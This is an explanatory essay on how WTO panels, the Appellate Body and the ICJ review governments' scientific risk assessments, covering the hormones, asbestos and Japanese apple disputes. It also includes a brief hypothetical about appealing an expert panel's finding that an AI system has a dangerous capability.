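# How the WTO and the International Court of Justice Review Scientific Risk Assessments, and How an AI Capability Finding Could Be Reviewed on Appeal

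## What a standard of review is, and how the WTO and the ICJ meet scientific disputes

International courts and tribunals sometimes have to rule on government decisions that rest on disputed science. For example, a state might ban beef from hormone-treated cattle because its scientists suspect a cancer risk, while the exporting state argues that the evidence shows no such risk. The adjudicators who hear the dispute are trained in law or trade policy. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main treaties on international trade, has handled such cases since 1995. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, has faced the same difficulty, for example in a case about Japanese whaling.

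The adjudicators cannot redo the science, because they have no laboratory and little time, and they depend largely on what the parties submit. But if they simply accepted the government's conclusion, any state could justify a trade barrier with a favorable scientific report, and the treaty would restrain nobody. They have to take a position between these extremes, and the standard of review is the rule that sets how much they defer to the government's conclusion.

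### Standard of review, standard of proof, burden of proof

A standard of review is how closely an adjudicator examines a decision that someone else has made. In *Standard of Review*, an encyclopedia entry on arbitration between foreign investors and states, Paine (2018) describes it as how intensely a tribunal scrutinizes a state's earlier findings of fact or law.

The standard of review differs from the burden of proof, which determines which party has to prove a point, and from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be before a fact counts as established. Zavala Achurra and Salas Kantor, in *Towards a Predictable Standard of Proof in International Adjudication*, complain that international tribunals apply the standard of proof with little method and often side with the party whose evidence they find more persuasive.

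Suppose a country bans imported cut flowers after its plant health agency concludes that a beetle could arrive with them, and the exporting country sues. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof determines how sure the tribunal must be of a fact before relying on it, such as the fact that inspectors found beetles in three shipments last year. The standard of review determines what the tribunal asks about the agency's conclusion. A tribunal could demand very strong proof that inspectors found the beetles and still give the agency wide latitude in the conclusions it draws from that fact.

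Paine places the possible standards on a continuum between total deference and de novo review, in which the adjudicator decides the question afresh and gives the first decision no weight. Four points on it, applied to the flowers:

| Standard | What the tribunal asks |
|---|---|
| De novo review | Could the beetle arrive with the flowers? |
| Reasonableness | Could a competent agency reach this conclusion on this evidence? |
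| Procedural check | Did the agency take the steps the law requires, such as examining the evidence and hearing the importers? |
| Total deference | Did the agency reach this conclusion? |

Treaties rarely specify which of these applies. One exception is the WTO's Anti-dumping Agreement, which covers extra duties on goods that exporters sell abroad too cheaply. Under its test, as Du (2010) explains in *Standard of Review under the SPS Agreement after EC-Hormones II*, a national authority's evaluation stands if the authority established the facts properly and evaluated them in an unbiased and objective way, even if the adjudicators might have reached a different conclusion. Where a treaty sets no standard, Paine explains, adjudicators settle it themselves under their inherent power to regulate their own procedure. The treaty's wording can still favor a particular standard. For example, a clause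 that lets a state do whatever it "considers necessary" for its security leaves a tribunal little to check beyond good faith.

### Two reasons to defer

Deference means giving weight to the first decision because of who made it or how they made it. Shirlow (2022), in *Deference and the Practice of International Law*, distinguishes it from a lack of jurisdiction. A court defers only when it could decide a question itself but still gives weight to someone else's authority, so declining to answer a question it has no authority over is not deference.

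The usual reasons for deferring to the first decision-maker are that it knows more or that it has the right to choose. Fahner (2020), in *Judicial Deference in International Adjudication*, calls these epistemic deference and constitutional deference.

The case for epistemic deference is mostly practical. Paine points out that adjudicators are badly placed to gather and weigh complex information about risk, follow a developing situation, or consult widely. Even when they have the right documents, they often lack the training to analyse them. A plant health agency can do all of this, and can revise its conclusions later.

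But expertise justifies deference only if the agency has it and used it. In Paine's account, formal responsibility for a field is not enough. The argument also doesn't cover questions on which the adjudicators are the experts, especially the meaning of the treaty. Guzman, in *Determining the Appropriate Standard of Review in WTO Disputes*, weighs an agency's expertise against its possible bias. In the flower case, the agency that knows most about beetles may also want to please domestic growers. Some scholars therefore want tribunals to appoint independent experts instead of deferring. That helps with the appearance of favouritism, but a tribunal that prefers its own experts' answer to the agency's comes close to conducting de novo review through them.

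Constitutional deference rests on democratic legitimacy. According to Paine, it is strongest when an elected legislature made the decision and the decision depends on a contentious value judgement, such as how much health protection a society wants. Administrators and courts have a weaker claim to deference. Paine also considers legitimacy a generally weaker ground for deference than expertise, partly because the decision affects foreigners who cannot vote in the country that made it. In *Clayton v Canada* (2015), an investment tribunal acknowledged the special legitimacy of elected authorities, but also noted that international adjudicators have the advantages of independence and distance from domestic pressures.

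Fahner supports epistemic deference as a prudent admission of limited expertise. He thinks the case for constitutional deference depends on how much power the reviewing court has over the domestic legal order. Shirlow thinks there are other reasons to defer, and that one act of deference can rest on several at once. For instance, deference can save effort when two equally competent bodies would otherwise decide the same question twice.

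Shirlow reports that the legal scholar Caroline Foster objects to the term "standard of review" because the main job of international adjudication is to settle disputes. Paine records Foster's further warning that too much attention to deference may weaken international courts as a means of securing states' shared interests. The objection has some force where the harm crosses borders, because states other than the one asking for deference also bear the risk.

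### The WTO: who decides, and under what rules

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a state that believes another has broken a WTO treaty first requests consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can ask for a WTO panel, which has three members unless the parties agree on five. Panel members are typically trade officials, trade law scholars, or people who have argued or decided earlier cases, and none of them has to be a scientist. The panel reports its findings to the member states, who adopt the report unless they decide by consensus to reject it, so the winning side can prevent a rejection on its own.

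The losing side may appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats, three of whose members hear each case. Appeals cover only issues of law. The Appellate Body can uphold, modify or reverse the WTO panel's legal conclusions, but, as Du notes, it cannot remand a case, meaning send it back to the panel to decide again. If it reverses a conclusion and the panel's report contains too few facts to finish the analysis, the dispute stays unresolved.

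Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals. The member states may not consider a report for adoption until an appeal is complete, so a losing state can now stall a ruling by appealing.

Article 11 of the same dispute settlement rules (the DSU) is the nearest thing the WTO has to a general standard of review. A WTO panel should make "an objective assessment of the matter before it", which covers the facts, whether the treaty applies, and whether the state complied. *DSU Article 11 and Appellate Review* (2020), a trade law commentary, traces the phrase to the rules that came out of the Tokyo Round, a series of trade negotiations held before the WTO was founded in 1995.

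States can also use Article 11 to challenge a WTO panel's fact-finding on appeal. The Appellate Body in principle cannot review findings of fact, but whether the panel assessed the facts objectively counts as a question of law. A state can therefore present its objection to the findings as a claim that the panel breached Article 11.

It is much less clear what "objective" requires. Du calls the phrase "singularly unhelpful" and argues that very deferential review and very intrusive review could both satisfy it. This seems right as a reading of the words, because an adjudicator can be objective in assessing either whether the beetle will arrive or whether the agency reasoned well. The Appellate Body first had to interpret the phrase in the dispute over hormone-treated beef.

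### The SPS Agreement, and the difference between assessing a risk and accepting it

Most of the WTO's scientific disputes arise under its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement. The agreement governs SPS measures, which are trade restrictions meant to protect human, animal or plant life or health from risks such as pests, diseases, additives and toxins. Four of its provisions recur in the case law.

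- Article 2.2: a state may apply an SPS measure only to the extent necessary, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.7 contains the exception.
- Article 3.3: a state may protect its population more strictly than the relevant international standard would. It needs either a scientific justification or a higher chosen level of protection, and in both cases the measure must still comply with the rest of the agreement. For food, the international standards come from a body called the Codex Alimentarius Commission, and a state that conforms to them enjoys a presumption that its measure is lawful.
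- Article 5.1: a state must base its SPS measures on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances", taking into account the assessment techniques that international organisations have developed.
- Article 5.7: where the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, a state may act provisionally on the information available. It must then look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period.

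Under Articles 2.2 and 5.7 together, a state with too little evidence for a permanent ban may have enough for a temporary one, provided it keeps investigating. Much then depends on who decides that the evidence is "insufficient", the state or the WTO panel.

The agreement also separates assessing a risk from choosing a level of protection against it. A risk assessment is a scientific evaluation. For pests and diseases, it means evaluating how likely they are to enter, establish themselves or spread, along with the biological and economic consequences. For additives, contaminants and toxins in food, it means evaluating "the potential for adverse effects" on health, and the definition does not mention likelihood. The appropriate level of protection is the level that the state itself considers appropriate. According to the agreement, many governments call this the "acceptable level of risk".

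Suppose scientists estimate that a residue in meat will cause one extra cancer for every million people who eat it. That estimate is a risk assessment, and other scientists can show that it is wrong. But no experiment can settle whether a risk of one in a million is tolerable. One state may accept the risk and another may ban the meat, even if they agree on all the facts.

When a state chooses its levels of protection, it may not vary them arbitrarily between situations if the differences lead to discrimination or a disguised barrier to trade (Article 5.5). It also may not restrict trade more than necessary to reach the level it chose (Article 5.6).

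Epistemic deference applies to the estimate of the risk, and constitutional deference applies to the decision about how much risk to tolerate. The estimate and the decision are harder to separate in real disputes, because a cautious government may want its scientists to take weak signals seriously, and that preference then shapes the estimate.

Article 11.2 directs a WTO panel to seek scientific advice from experts it chooses in consultation with the parties. But in a 1998 case about Japanese import rules, which Du quotes, the panel stated that neither it nor its experts had the power to conduct their own risk assessment.

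### The ICJ: one instance and no written standard

Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, only states may be parties to a case, and the Court hears a dispute only if they have consented. States can consent by referring the case to the Court together, by signing a treaty that sends such disputes there, or by each declaring in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. The Court's judgment is final and cannot be appealed. When the Court reviews a scientific decision, it is therefore usually reviewing a government's work, and no lower court has examined the evidence first.

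The ICJ's Statute sets no standard of review, not even a general one like the WTO's "objective assessment". It requires the Court to give reasons for its judgments and, if one side fails to appear, to satisfy itself that the other side's claim is well founded in fact and law. It neither requires nor forbids the judges to decide a scientific question afresh, so they had to supply a standard themselves when they ruled on Australia's challenge to Japan's whaling programme in 2014.

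Parties before the ICJ may call their own scientific experts, and the judges may question them at the hearing. Under Article 50, the Court may also ask any person or organisation to carry out an enquiry or give an expert opinion. It may request information from international organisations, and its rules may provide for assessors, who sit with the judges but have no vote. The Court does not have to use any of these powers and can decide a scientific dispute on the parties' evidence alone, whereas a WTO panel in an SPS case "should" take expert advice.

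Scientific knowledge may also change after the judgment. A party can apply for revision if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew at the time. It must apply within six months of the discovery and ten years of the judgment. The Statute does not settle whether a new study of old data would count as such a fact.

### The same problem with an AI system

An agreement to limit AI development could put an appeals body in a similar position. No such agreement is in force, so this case is hypothetical and the reasoning is by analogy. Suppose that states agree to halt the training of any AI system once an expert panel finds that it has a named capability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. The expert panel makes such a finding, and the state where the system is being trained appeals. The appeals judges are no better able to redo the tests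 than a WTO panel is to redo a cancer study, but if they accept every finding, the right of appeal is meaningless. Unlike a government, the expert panel is not choosing how much risk its own people will bear, because the states made that choice when they wrote the training trigger, the condition that brings on the halt. The expert panel's claim to deference would then rest mainly on its expertise and on whether it used that expertise in the case.

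## 1995–2003: "Objective assessment" and the first WTO rulings on contested science

In the 1980s the European Communities (now the European Union) banned meat from cattle that had received any of six hormones to make them grow faster. Three occur naturally in animals (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). The ban applied to European farmers as well as to importers. Farmers in the United States and Canada had long been allowed to use the hormones, and in 1996 both governments challenged the ban at the WTO.

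The same three WTO panelists heard both cases, with advice from a group of scientists. In August 1997 they ruled against Europe, mainly because they found that the ban was not based on a risk assessment. All three governments appealed parts of the ruling. The WTO Appellate Body decided the appeals in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), where it first tried to define how closely a panel should examine a state's science.

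### Europe asks for a reasonableness test

Europe complained that the WTO panel had weighed the science for itself and sided with the majority of its own experts. Europe wanted a "deferential reasonableness standard", under which a panel would accept any scientifically plausible inference a state drew from the data. Europe based this standard on Article 17.6 of the Anti-dumping Agreement, which protects a national authority's proper and unbiased evaluation of the facts. It argued that the same principle should govern all highly complex factual questions, including risks to health.

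The Appellate Body declined to borrow the anti-dumping rule, Article 17.6. The SPS Agreement contains no standard of review, and nothing in its text suggests that the member states meant to adopt this one. Ministers had agreed to consider, after three years, whether Article 17.6 was "capable of general application", so they evidently knew that it did not yet apply generally. A standard with no clear basis in the treaty could also upset the balance between the powers that states had given the WTO and those they had kept, and the adjudicators had no authority to change that balance.

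According to Du, Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, one of the three members who heard the appeal, later gave a further reason. The Anti-dumping Agreement requires national authorities to publish notices, hear the interested parties and examine specified issues when they investigate, so a WTO panel has a record to review. The SPS Agreement requires no comparable investigation. The Appellate Body held in the hormones case that a state need not carry out its own risk assessment, or show that it looked at one before it acted. The state may defend its measure with an assessment by another state or an international organisation.

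Du objects that a state might follow a procedure just as formal as an anti-dumping investigation, and Ehlermann and his co-author admitted that this would probably not earn it any deference. Du also finds it strange that WTO panels should defer on import duties, where only money is at stake, but not on human health. The first objection seems stronger, because Ehlermann's reason explains why a state without a proper record gets no deference, but not why a state with a good one should be treated the same way.

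Having found that Article 17.6 did not apply, the Appellate Body turned to Article 11 of the dispute settlement rules. It held that WTO panels must make an objective assessment of the facts, which is "neither *de novo* review as such, nor 'total deference'". Panels are poorly suited to deciding scientific questions afresh, and if they deferred totally to national authorities, they could not be sure of assessing the facts objectively.

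But Europe had asked for a plausibility test, which lies somewhere between total deference and no deference. The Appellate Body rejected that test because it was not in the treaty, and did not explain what a WTO panel should do when a scientific conclusion is plausible but most of the panel's experts reject it.

The Appellate Body was much clearer about its own review of WTO panels. A panel breaches Article 11 if it deliberately disregards or wilfully distorts the evidence, an error so serious that it casts doubt on the panel's good faith. The panel in this case had misquoted one of its experts and misreported what several of them thought about the illegal use of hormones. The Appellate Body acknowledged both mistakes but found no breach because it saw no bad faith. Du points out that this test misses honest mistakes, which are the more likely kind when people without scientific training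 handle technical evidence. The panel's reading of the science was therefore better protected on appeal than Europe's reading had been before the panel.

### Why the ban still failed

Under Article 5.1 a state must base its measure on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body took this to mean that the results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, or reasonably support it. On several points its interpretation favored Europe:

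- The risk does not have to reach any minimum size, and the state does not have to express it as a number.
- The assessment may cover risks outside the laboratory, such as farmers giving their cattle too much of a hormone or inspectors failing to notice.
- The initial burden of proof lies on the complaining state, which must first make out a case that the measure breaks the agreement.

The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's finding that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. The legislative record showed real public anxiety about cancer and about a black market in veterinary drugs, and European beef producers could not use the hormones either. The remaining issue was whether the science supported the ban.

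Some of the studies before the WTO panel had examined the hormones as growth promoters. These included a 1982 report by European scientific committees and two later reports by a joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies. Most or all of these studies judged the hormones, apart from MGA, safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

Europe put more weight on a 1987 set of monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and on articles and opinions by individual scientists. These showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones or the classes they belong to, but none evaluated the residues in meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body considered them relevant but not specific enough. The gap was serious because the natural hormones also occur in milk, vegetables and untreated meat, and a regulator can't work out how much danger a small extra dose adds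 just from evidence that a hormone can cause cancer.

There was almost no evidence on MGA. The United States and Canada declined to hand over the assessments they knew of, saying the material was commercially confidential. Europe based its argument on MGA's similarity to progesterone, but offered no study of how similar the two are or of how MGA residues affect people. Europe lost on this point even though its opponents had withheld the data.

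Europe's argument about misuse failed for a similar reason. The Appellate Body agreed that a risk assessment could cover misuse, and corrected the WTO panel for excluding it. But it found only one study that discussed the problem systematically. That study, a conference paper, offered a theoretical framework but did not investigate what was happening on farms or at borders, so it was at best the beginning of an assessment.

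### Dr Lucier's estimate

At a meeting in February 1997, Dr Lucier, one of the WTO panel's experts, estimated the risk from treated meat. He said that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer, and that perhaps several thousand of those cases were related to oestrogens from all outside sources, including food. He estimated that one of those 110,000 cases would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogens for growth, even if farmers used them as prescribed.

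The WTO panel misunderstood him. It took the figure to cover all the oestrogen in treated meat, when he meant only the small part that farmers had added, and it dismissed the estimate as "not a scientifically identified risk". The Appellate Body corrected the misreading. It even worked out in a footnote that, if Lucier was right, up to 371 people in the European Union could get cancer, one for each million of its population. (He had spoken only of women, so his estimate implies about half that number.)

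The Appellate Body then gave the estimate little weight. Lucier had not presented his figure as the result of research he had done or supervised on hormone residues in meat. The studies that did address those residues had reached the opposite conclusion, and the Appellate Body did not consider his "single divergent opinion" enough to overturn them.

### A rule for minority science

The treatment of Lucier is harder to understand given paragraph 194 of the same report, where the Appellate Body wrote that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion and may record dissenting views as well as the mainstream one. It added that most governments follow the mainstream, but equally responsible governments may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The case for letting them do so is strongest when the risk is life-threatening and seems imminent.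 The European Commission, which had lost the case, highlighted this passage in a statement that the University of Reading keeps online, and called the report a valuable contribution.

If a government may follow a minority view, it is odd to require that view to overturn the majority's. It should be enough that the view reasonably supports the measure. The Appellate Body probably had in mind scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand", a phrase from the same paragraph. Lucier was an expert, but he did not base his number on a study of residues. On this reading, a dissenting scientist needs relevant research as well as good credentials, and the hormones ban failed for lack of that research.

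The WTO Appellate Body soon applied the same rule outside the SPS Agreement. Canada challenged France's 1997 ban on chrysotile asbestos under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, which allows restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health. On the standard of proof, Canada argued that when the evidence conflicts, a panel has to decide which side has the greater weight of it. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body replied by repeating the passage from the hormones report. It said that a state setting health policy need not follow majority scientific opinion, so a panel need not decide such a case on the "preponderant" weight of the evidence.

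France won without needing the rule, because all four of the WTO panel's experts agreed that chrysotile endangers health, and international bodies had recognised it as a cause of cancer since 1977. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's reading of the evidence. *WTO Upholds French Ban on Chrysotile*, an account by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, reports the reaction of Aimee Gonzales of the conservation group WWF. She granted that the evidence in this case was overwhelming, but took the ruling to mean that governments could choose maximum protection even where scientists disagree. No state had yet successfully defended such a choice in an SPS dispute.

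### Japan's apples

Japan sought more deference to its own view of the science in a dispute about fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Fire blight was first reported in New York State in 1793 and had reached New Zealand by 1919 and Britain by 1957. Japan said it was free of the disease, and the United States accepted this for the purposes of the case.

Japan set ten conditions for American apples to keep fire blight out. The apples had to come from designated orchards in Washington or Oregon with no diseased trees. Each orchard needed a 500-metre buffer zone, and one diseased plant inside the zone disqualified the whole orchard. Inspectors had to visit at least three times a year. Growers had to disinfect the apples, the harvesting containers and the packing facility with chlorine.

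According to the WTO Appellate Body's *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2003), the WTO panel examined how the bacteria could spread from imported apples to plants in Japan. It found that ripe apples without symptoms, the only kind the United States said it exported, were unlikely to be infected, and that bacteria on their surface were very rare. Even if an infected apple reached Japan, the panel considered it unlikely that the bacteria would get from the fruit to a living plant, and no experiment had shown this happening. The panel concluded that the risk was negligible and that Japan's conditions were "clearly disproportionate" to it. Japan therefore lacked sufficient scientific evidence for them under Article 2.2.

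On appeal, Japan asked for "a certain degree of discretion" in how an importing state chooses, weighs and evaluates evidence. Its reasons were that fire blight had repeatedly crossed oceans, that nobody had established how, and that trade was growing fast. Japan called its approach prudent as well as scientific, and argued that the WTO panel, which had instead followed its experts, should have judged the American case in light of that approach.

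The Appellate Body rejected the argument, repeating that total deference to national authorities would not produce an objective assessment. As in 1998, it answered a state's request for some deference by explaining why the state could not have total deference. It held that WTO panels may rely on their experts, have a margin of discretion in weighing the evidence, and need not give precedence to the importing state's approach.

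Japan's fallback defence was Article 5.7, which allows provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Japan argued that some questions about fire blight remained open despite two centuries of research, and that this "unresolved uncertainty" was enough. The Appellate Body held that uncertainty is different from insufficient evidence, and that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. In this case there was plenty of good evidence on how apples might spread the disease. A state therefore cannot use Article 5.7 to justify more caution than the evidence supports merely because some scientific questions remain open.

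### A middle course on paper

By 2003 the Appellate Body had ruled in four disputes under the SPS Agreement, and the state defending its measure had lost all four on scientific grounds.

| Dispute | Measure | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| *EC – Hormones* (1998) | Ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle | No risk assessment reasonably supported the ban |
| *Australia – Salmon* (1998) | Ban on uncooked salmon | Australia had not properly evaluated how likely fish diseases were to enter |
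| *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999) | Separate quarantine tests for each variety of certain fruits | Too little evidence that varieties needed separate tests |
| *Japan – Apples* (2003) | Ten conditions against fire blight | The conditions were out of proportion to a negligible risk |

Du later concluded that WTO panels in this period had acted like risk assessors, conducting something close to de novo review while denying it, and he cites other scholars who thought the same. In the 1999 case, for example, the panel said it had no power to assess the risk itself, yet it went straight to its experts' opinions without first setting out Japan's scientific reasons. Du thought panels should have started from the state's approach, unless it was unreasonable, and asked whether the evidence supported the measure in that light.

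The losses are weaker evidence for this view than they look, because there were only four disputes and governments choose which measures to challenge, presumably starting with those hardest to defend. Some of these measures might well have failed a reasonableness test too. Europe had no study of residues that supported its ban, and Japan could not show that apples had ever carried fire blight to a new plant. Du does not argue that the two rulings against Japan were wrong. His better evidence is how the WTO panels reasoned, because a tribunal that starts with its own experts' answer can easily end up judging the state by that answer.

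The Appellate Body set some limits on how WTO panels could use their experts. In the 1999 case, it reversed one finding against Japan because the United States had not made out that part of its case, and a panel may not use its power to investigate to rule for a complaining state that has failed to do so. The reversal gave no extra weight to Japan's own reading of the science.

None of the four disputes properly tested the minority-science rule, because no state relied on dissenting scientists who had studied the exact risk in question. Europe kept its ban after 1998 and paid for 17 new studies of the hormones, which became the basis of its defence in the second hormones appeal, in 2008.

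## 2008: The hormones appeal that protected minority science

After the 1998 ruling, a WTO arbitrator gave Europe 15 months to bring its hormones ban into line with the SPS Agreement. On 12 May 1999, the day before the deadline, Europe told the WTO that it could not yet lift the ban because it had started a new risk assessment and wanted to study the first results in more depth. WTO arbitrators valued the harm to meat exports at US$116.8 million for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada, and by 1 August 1999 both countries were charging duties of 100% on a range of European goods in retaliation.

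The new risk assessment drew on the 17 studies that the European Commission had funded. A scientific committee that advised the Commission on veterinary matters and public health published three opinions. In the first, in April 1999, it concluded that oestradiol-17β had to be considered a "complete carcinogen", a substance that can both start tumours and make them grow. The committee could not quantify the risk or identify a safe level for any of the six hormones, and it was most concerned about children who had not reached puberty. In May 2000 it considered newer reports, including one from a British committee and one from Europe's veterinary medicines committee, and left its conclusions unchanged. By April 2002 it had the final results of all 17 studies and again saw no reason to amend its conclusions.

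There was much less evidence against the other five hormones. The 2002 opinion reported no evidence that progesterone or testosterone could damage genes, and only weak effects for the three synthetic hormones. A directive of September 2003 therefore kept the ban on meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β as a permanent measure, which required a risk assessment under Article 5.1. The ban for the other five hormones became provisional under Article 5.7 while Europe looked for more complete information.

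Europe told the WTO that it had complied and that the sanctions should end. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept them, so Europe began its own case in November 2004. The United States argued in its *Oral Statement of the United States at the First Meeting* (USTR, 2005) that Europe had made no effort to show that it met the conditions in the dispute settlement rules, which allow sanctions to continue until the losing state removes the measure that broke the treaty. Europe was formally challenging the sanctions, but the outcome depended on whether its new science justified the ban.

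In March 2008 the WTO panel found that it did not. It held that the three opinions were not a proper risk assessment for oestradiol, and that there was enough evidence on the other five hormones to rule out a provisional ban. Europe appealed, and the Appellate Body issued its report, *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute*, in October 2008, along with a parallel ruling in Canada's case.

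### A test in four steps

Europe again asked for a form of reasonableness review, in which a WTO panel would look only for a "reasonable scientific basis" for the measure and would respect genuine scientific controversy. Australia, a third party, also wanted "considerable deference (but not total deference)". The United States replied that the Appellate Body had already rejected this standard in 1998.

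The WTO Appellate Body recalled that rejection and repeated its 1998 reading of Article 11, but this time it also explained what a panel should do. The state performs the risk assessment, and the panel reviews it. A panel that substitutes its own scientific judgement for the risk assessor's is conducting de novo review and exceeds its powers. Under paragraph 590 of the report, a panel must decide whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support the risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. The quoted phrase came up again in the ICJ's 2014 whaling case.

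Paragraph 591 divides this into steps:

1. Identify the scientific basis on which the state adopted the measure. It may be a minority view.
2. Check that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source, and that it has the rigour to count as legitimate science by the standards of the relevant scientific community. The community does not have to agree that it is correct.
3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, meaning that the evidence the state relied on gives its conclusions sufficient support.
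4. Check that the results of the risk assessment "sufficiently warrant" the measure, as the 1998 ruling already required.

In the example of the ban on imported flowers, suppose most entomologists think that cold storage kills the beetle, but the plant health agency relies on careful experiments published by one respected laboratory, in which some beetles survived. A WTO panel would review the agency's reasoning without asking whether most entomologists are right. It would have to start with the laboratory's work and ask whether the methods were sound. It would then ask whether survival in the laboratory supports the agency's conclusion that live beetles could arrive with the flowers, and whether that conclusion supports a ban.

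This order begins with the state's own approach, as Du thought earlier WTO panels should have done. It is also very close to what Europe had requested. A panel that follows these steps is asking whether a competent risk assessor could reach this conclusion on this evidence, though the Appellate Body never adopted the word "reasonableness". The main difference is that Europe spoke of "any reputable support" among scientists, while the Appellate Body also wants a panel to check the inferences from the science to the conclusion and from the conclusion to the measure.

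### What a WTO panel may ask its experts

A WTO panel can't apply these steps without scientific help. The WTO Appellate Body said in paragraph 592 that experts may assist with each step. For example, they may tell the panel which studies a risk assessment depends on, or whether a laboratory has a good reputation. But the panel may not ask them whether they would have done the risk assessment the same way and reached the same result.

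The experts' role can be no wider than the panel's. A panel that has no power to decide whether a risk assessment is correct cannot gain that power by asking six scientists for the correct answer and adopting it, because that would be de novo review done indirectly.

A vote among the experts is also unreliable for a practical reason. The panel in this case complained that few specialists were available, and that at least one party objected to every available candidate with extensive experience in risk analysis. A majority among the six experts selected this way is weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole. The Appellate Body agreed with Europe that a panel cannot properly rely on a majority of its experts to decide whether a risk assessment meets the treaty's requirements.

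In the flower case, a panel could ask an entomologist whether the experiments support the agency's conclusion that beetles can survive the journey, but it could not base its ruling on whether she thinks the beetles will arrive. According to paragraph 601, an expert may confirm that the evidence supports a conclusion even if she holds a different view. This can be hard, because a scientist who thinks a conclusion is wrong will often also think the evidence for it is too weak, and may not keep the two judgements separate.

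### The test applied to oestradiol

Europe's case for the permanent ban relied heavily on the claim that oestradiol is genotoxic, meaning that it can damage DNA. If oestradiol causes cancer only through its normal hormonal activity, some doses may be too small to do harm, and regulators can set a safe daily intake. JECFA, the joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies, had taken this approach. But Europe's scientists concluded that oestradiol is also genotoxic, that nobody could therefore identify a safe threshold, and that any extra exposure from meat was a potential risk.

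The WTO Appellate Body said that the panel should have applied its inquiry twice, first to Europe's evidence that oestradiol is genotoxic and then to Europe's reasons for concluding that no threshold could be set.

The panel had instead begun with its experts. It said it could not evaluate the data itself, so it asked the six scientists to evaluate Europe's opinions and the science behind them. Summaries of their answers made up the longest part of its reasoning. The panel generally followed the experts when most of them agreed, and when they diverged too much it accepted the position that seemed most specific and best supported. It concluded that the evidence in Europe's opinions did not show that oestradiol was genotoxic, or that residues in meat increased the risk of cancer.

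The Appellate Body objected that this was a survey of what scientists in general accepted. The 1999 opinion had cited several studies of genotoxicity and the 2002 opinion had discussed more, but the panel mentioned none of them in its analysis and gave no reason for leaving them out. The Appellate Body said the panel had "somewhat peremptorily decided what it considered to be the best science".

The panel also failed to deal with testimony that partly supported Europe. Dr Cogliano, one of its experts, said that both sides were relying on assumptions that the evidence had not demonstrated. Europe assumed that there was no threshold, while the United States and Canada assumed that there was one and that meat residues fell below it. This testimony did not establish which side was correct, but it helps Europe under a test of whether a state's reasoning is defensible, because it puts Europe's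 assumption on the same footing as its opponents'.

Dr Guttenplan's evidence was more detailed. Much of the scientific disagreement was about whether oestradiol damages DNA in living animals and not only in laboratory cultures. Another expert, Dr Boobis, saw no good evidence of such damage in living animals. Guttenplan pointed to a study, cited by Europe, in which a breakdown product of oestradiol reportedly caused mutations in the skin of live mice, and he called the evidence "much stronger" than before. He also thought that the amount of oestrogen a young child absorbed from treated meat might be within a factor of ten of the amount the child's body produced each day.

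When asked whether Europe had evaluated the specific risk from meat, Guttenplan said that it had done "a thorough job" of identifying the potential for harm, but that the evidence that harm would actually occur was weak. He said the animal experiments were of limited use, and there were basically no studies comparing people who ate treated meat with similar people who did not. The panel summarised this answer but did not discuss it further. The Appellate Body held that, since Europe was entitled to rely on a minority view, the panel had to explain why Guttenplan's testimony did not support it.

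Guttenplan also agreed with two other experts that there was "no appreciable risk of cancer" from oestradiol residues in treated meat. The panel had relied on this statement, which may be the most useful part of the testimony for a reader who wants to know whether the meat is safe. The Appellate Body said that it was not for the panel or its experts to decide whether an appreciable risk existed. That follows from the test, which greatly limits what a panel can decide.

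The Appellate Body did not side with Europe on every point. It upheld its 1998 requirement that Europe evaluate the specific risk from residues in treated meat, but it found that the panel had wrongly set aside evidence about farmers misusing the hormones. This time Europe had more than a theoretical framework. It had records of visits to American regulators and of failures in the American inspection system, and its committee had reported that misplaced and repeated implants seemed to occur often.

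### The American and Canadian reply

The United States and Canada argued that the panel had done its job, which under WTO rules includes weighing conflicting testimony. Canada said that a panel may give more weight to some experts than to others, and that this panel had met the scientists in person and could judge their credibility. Both governments could cite the 2003 ruling on Japan's apple import restrictions, which had allowed panels a margin of discretion.

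In paragraph 615, the WTO Appellate Body held that applying the wrong standard of review is a legal error, so a panel's discretion over the facts does not cover it. A panel that applies the wrong standard can therefore breach Article 11 even if it weighs every witness's testimony carefully. The Appellate Body added that this panel had also mishandled the testimony. The panel had reproduced statements that seemed to favour Europe without addressing their significance, and so had "effectively disregarded" evidence that might have mattered.

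The second part of the answer departs from the 1998 ruling, which had excused a panel's mistakes about its experts unless it had acted in bad faith. In 2008, the panel's failure to account for favourable testimony was enough to establish error, so a panel's reading of the science became easier to challenge on appeal.

The reply from the United States and Canada is still partly persuasive, because a panel that decides whether evidence gives "sufficient support" to a conclusion is to some extent weighing that evidence. Another panel could start with the state's studies, discuss every expert and reach the result it would have reached anyway. But it would have to give reasons that the losing side could challenge on appeal. For a state relying on a minority view, that is better than having its best witness summarised and then ignored.

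### Two experts and their own earlier work

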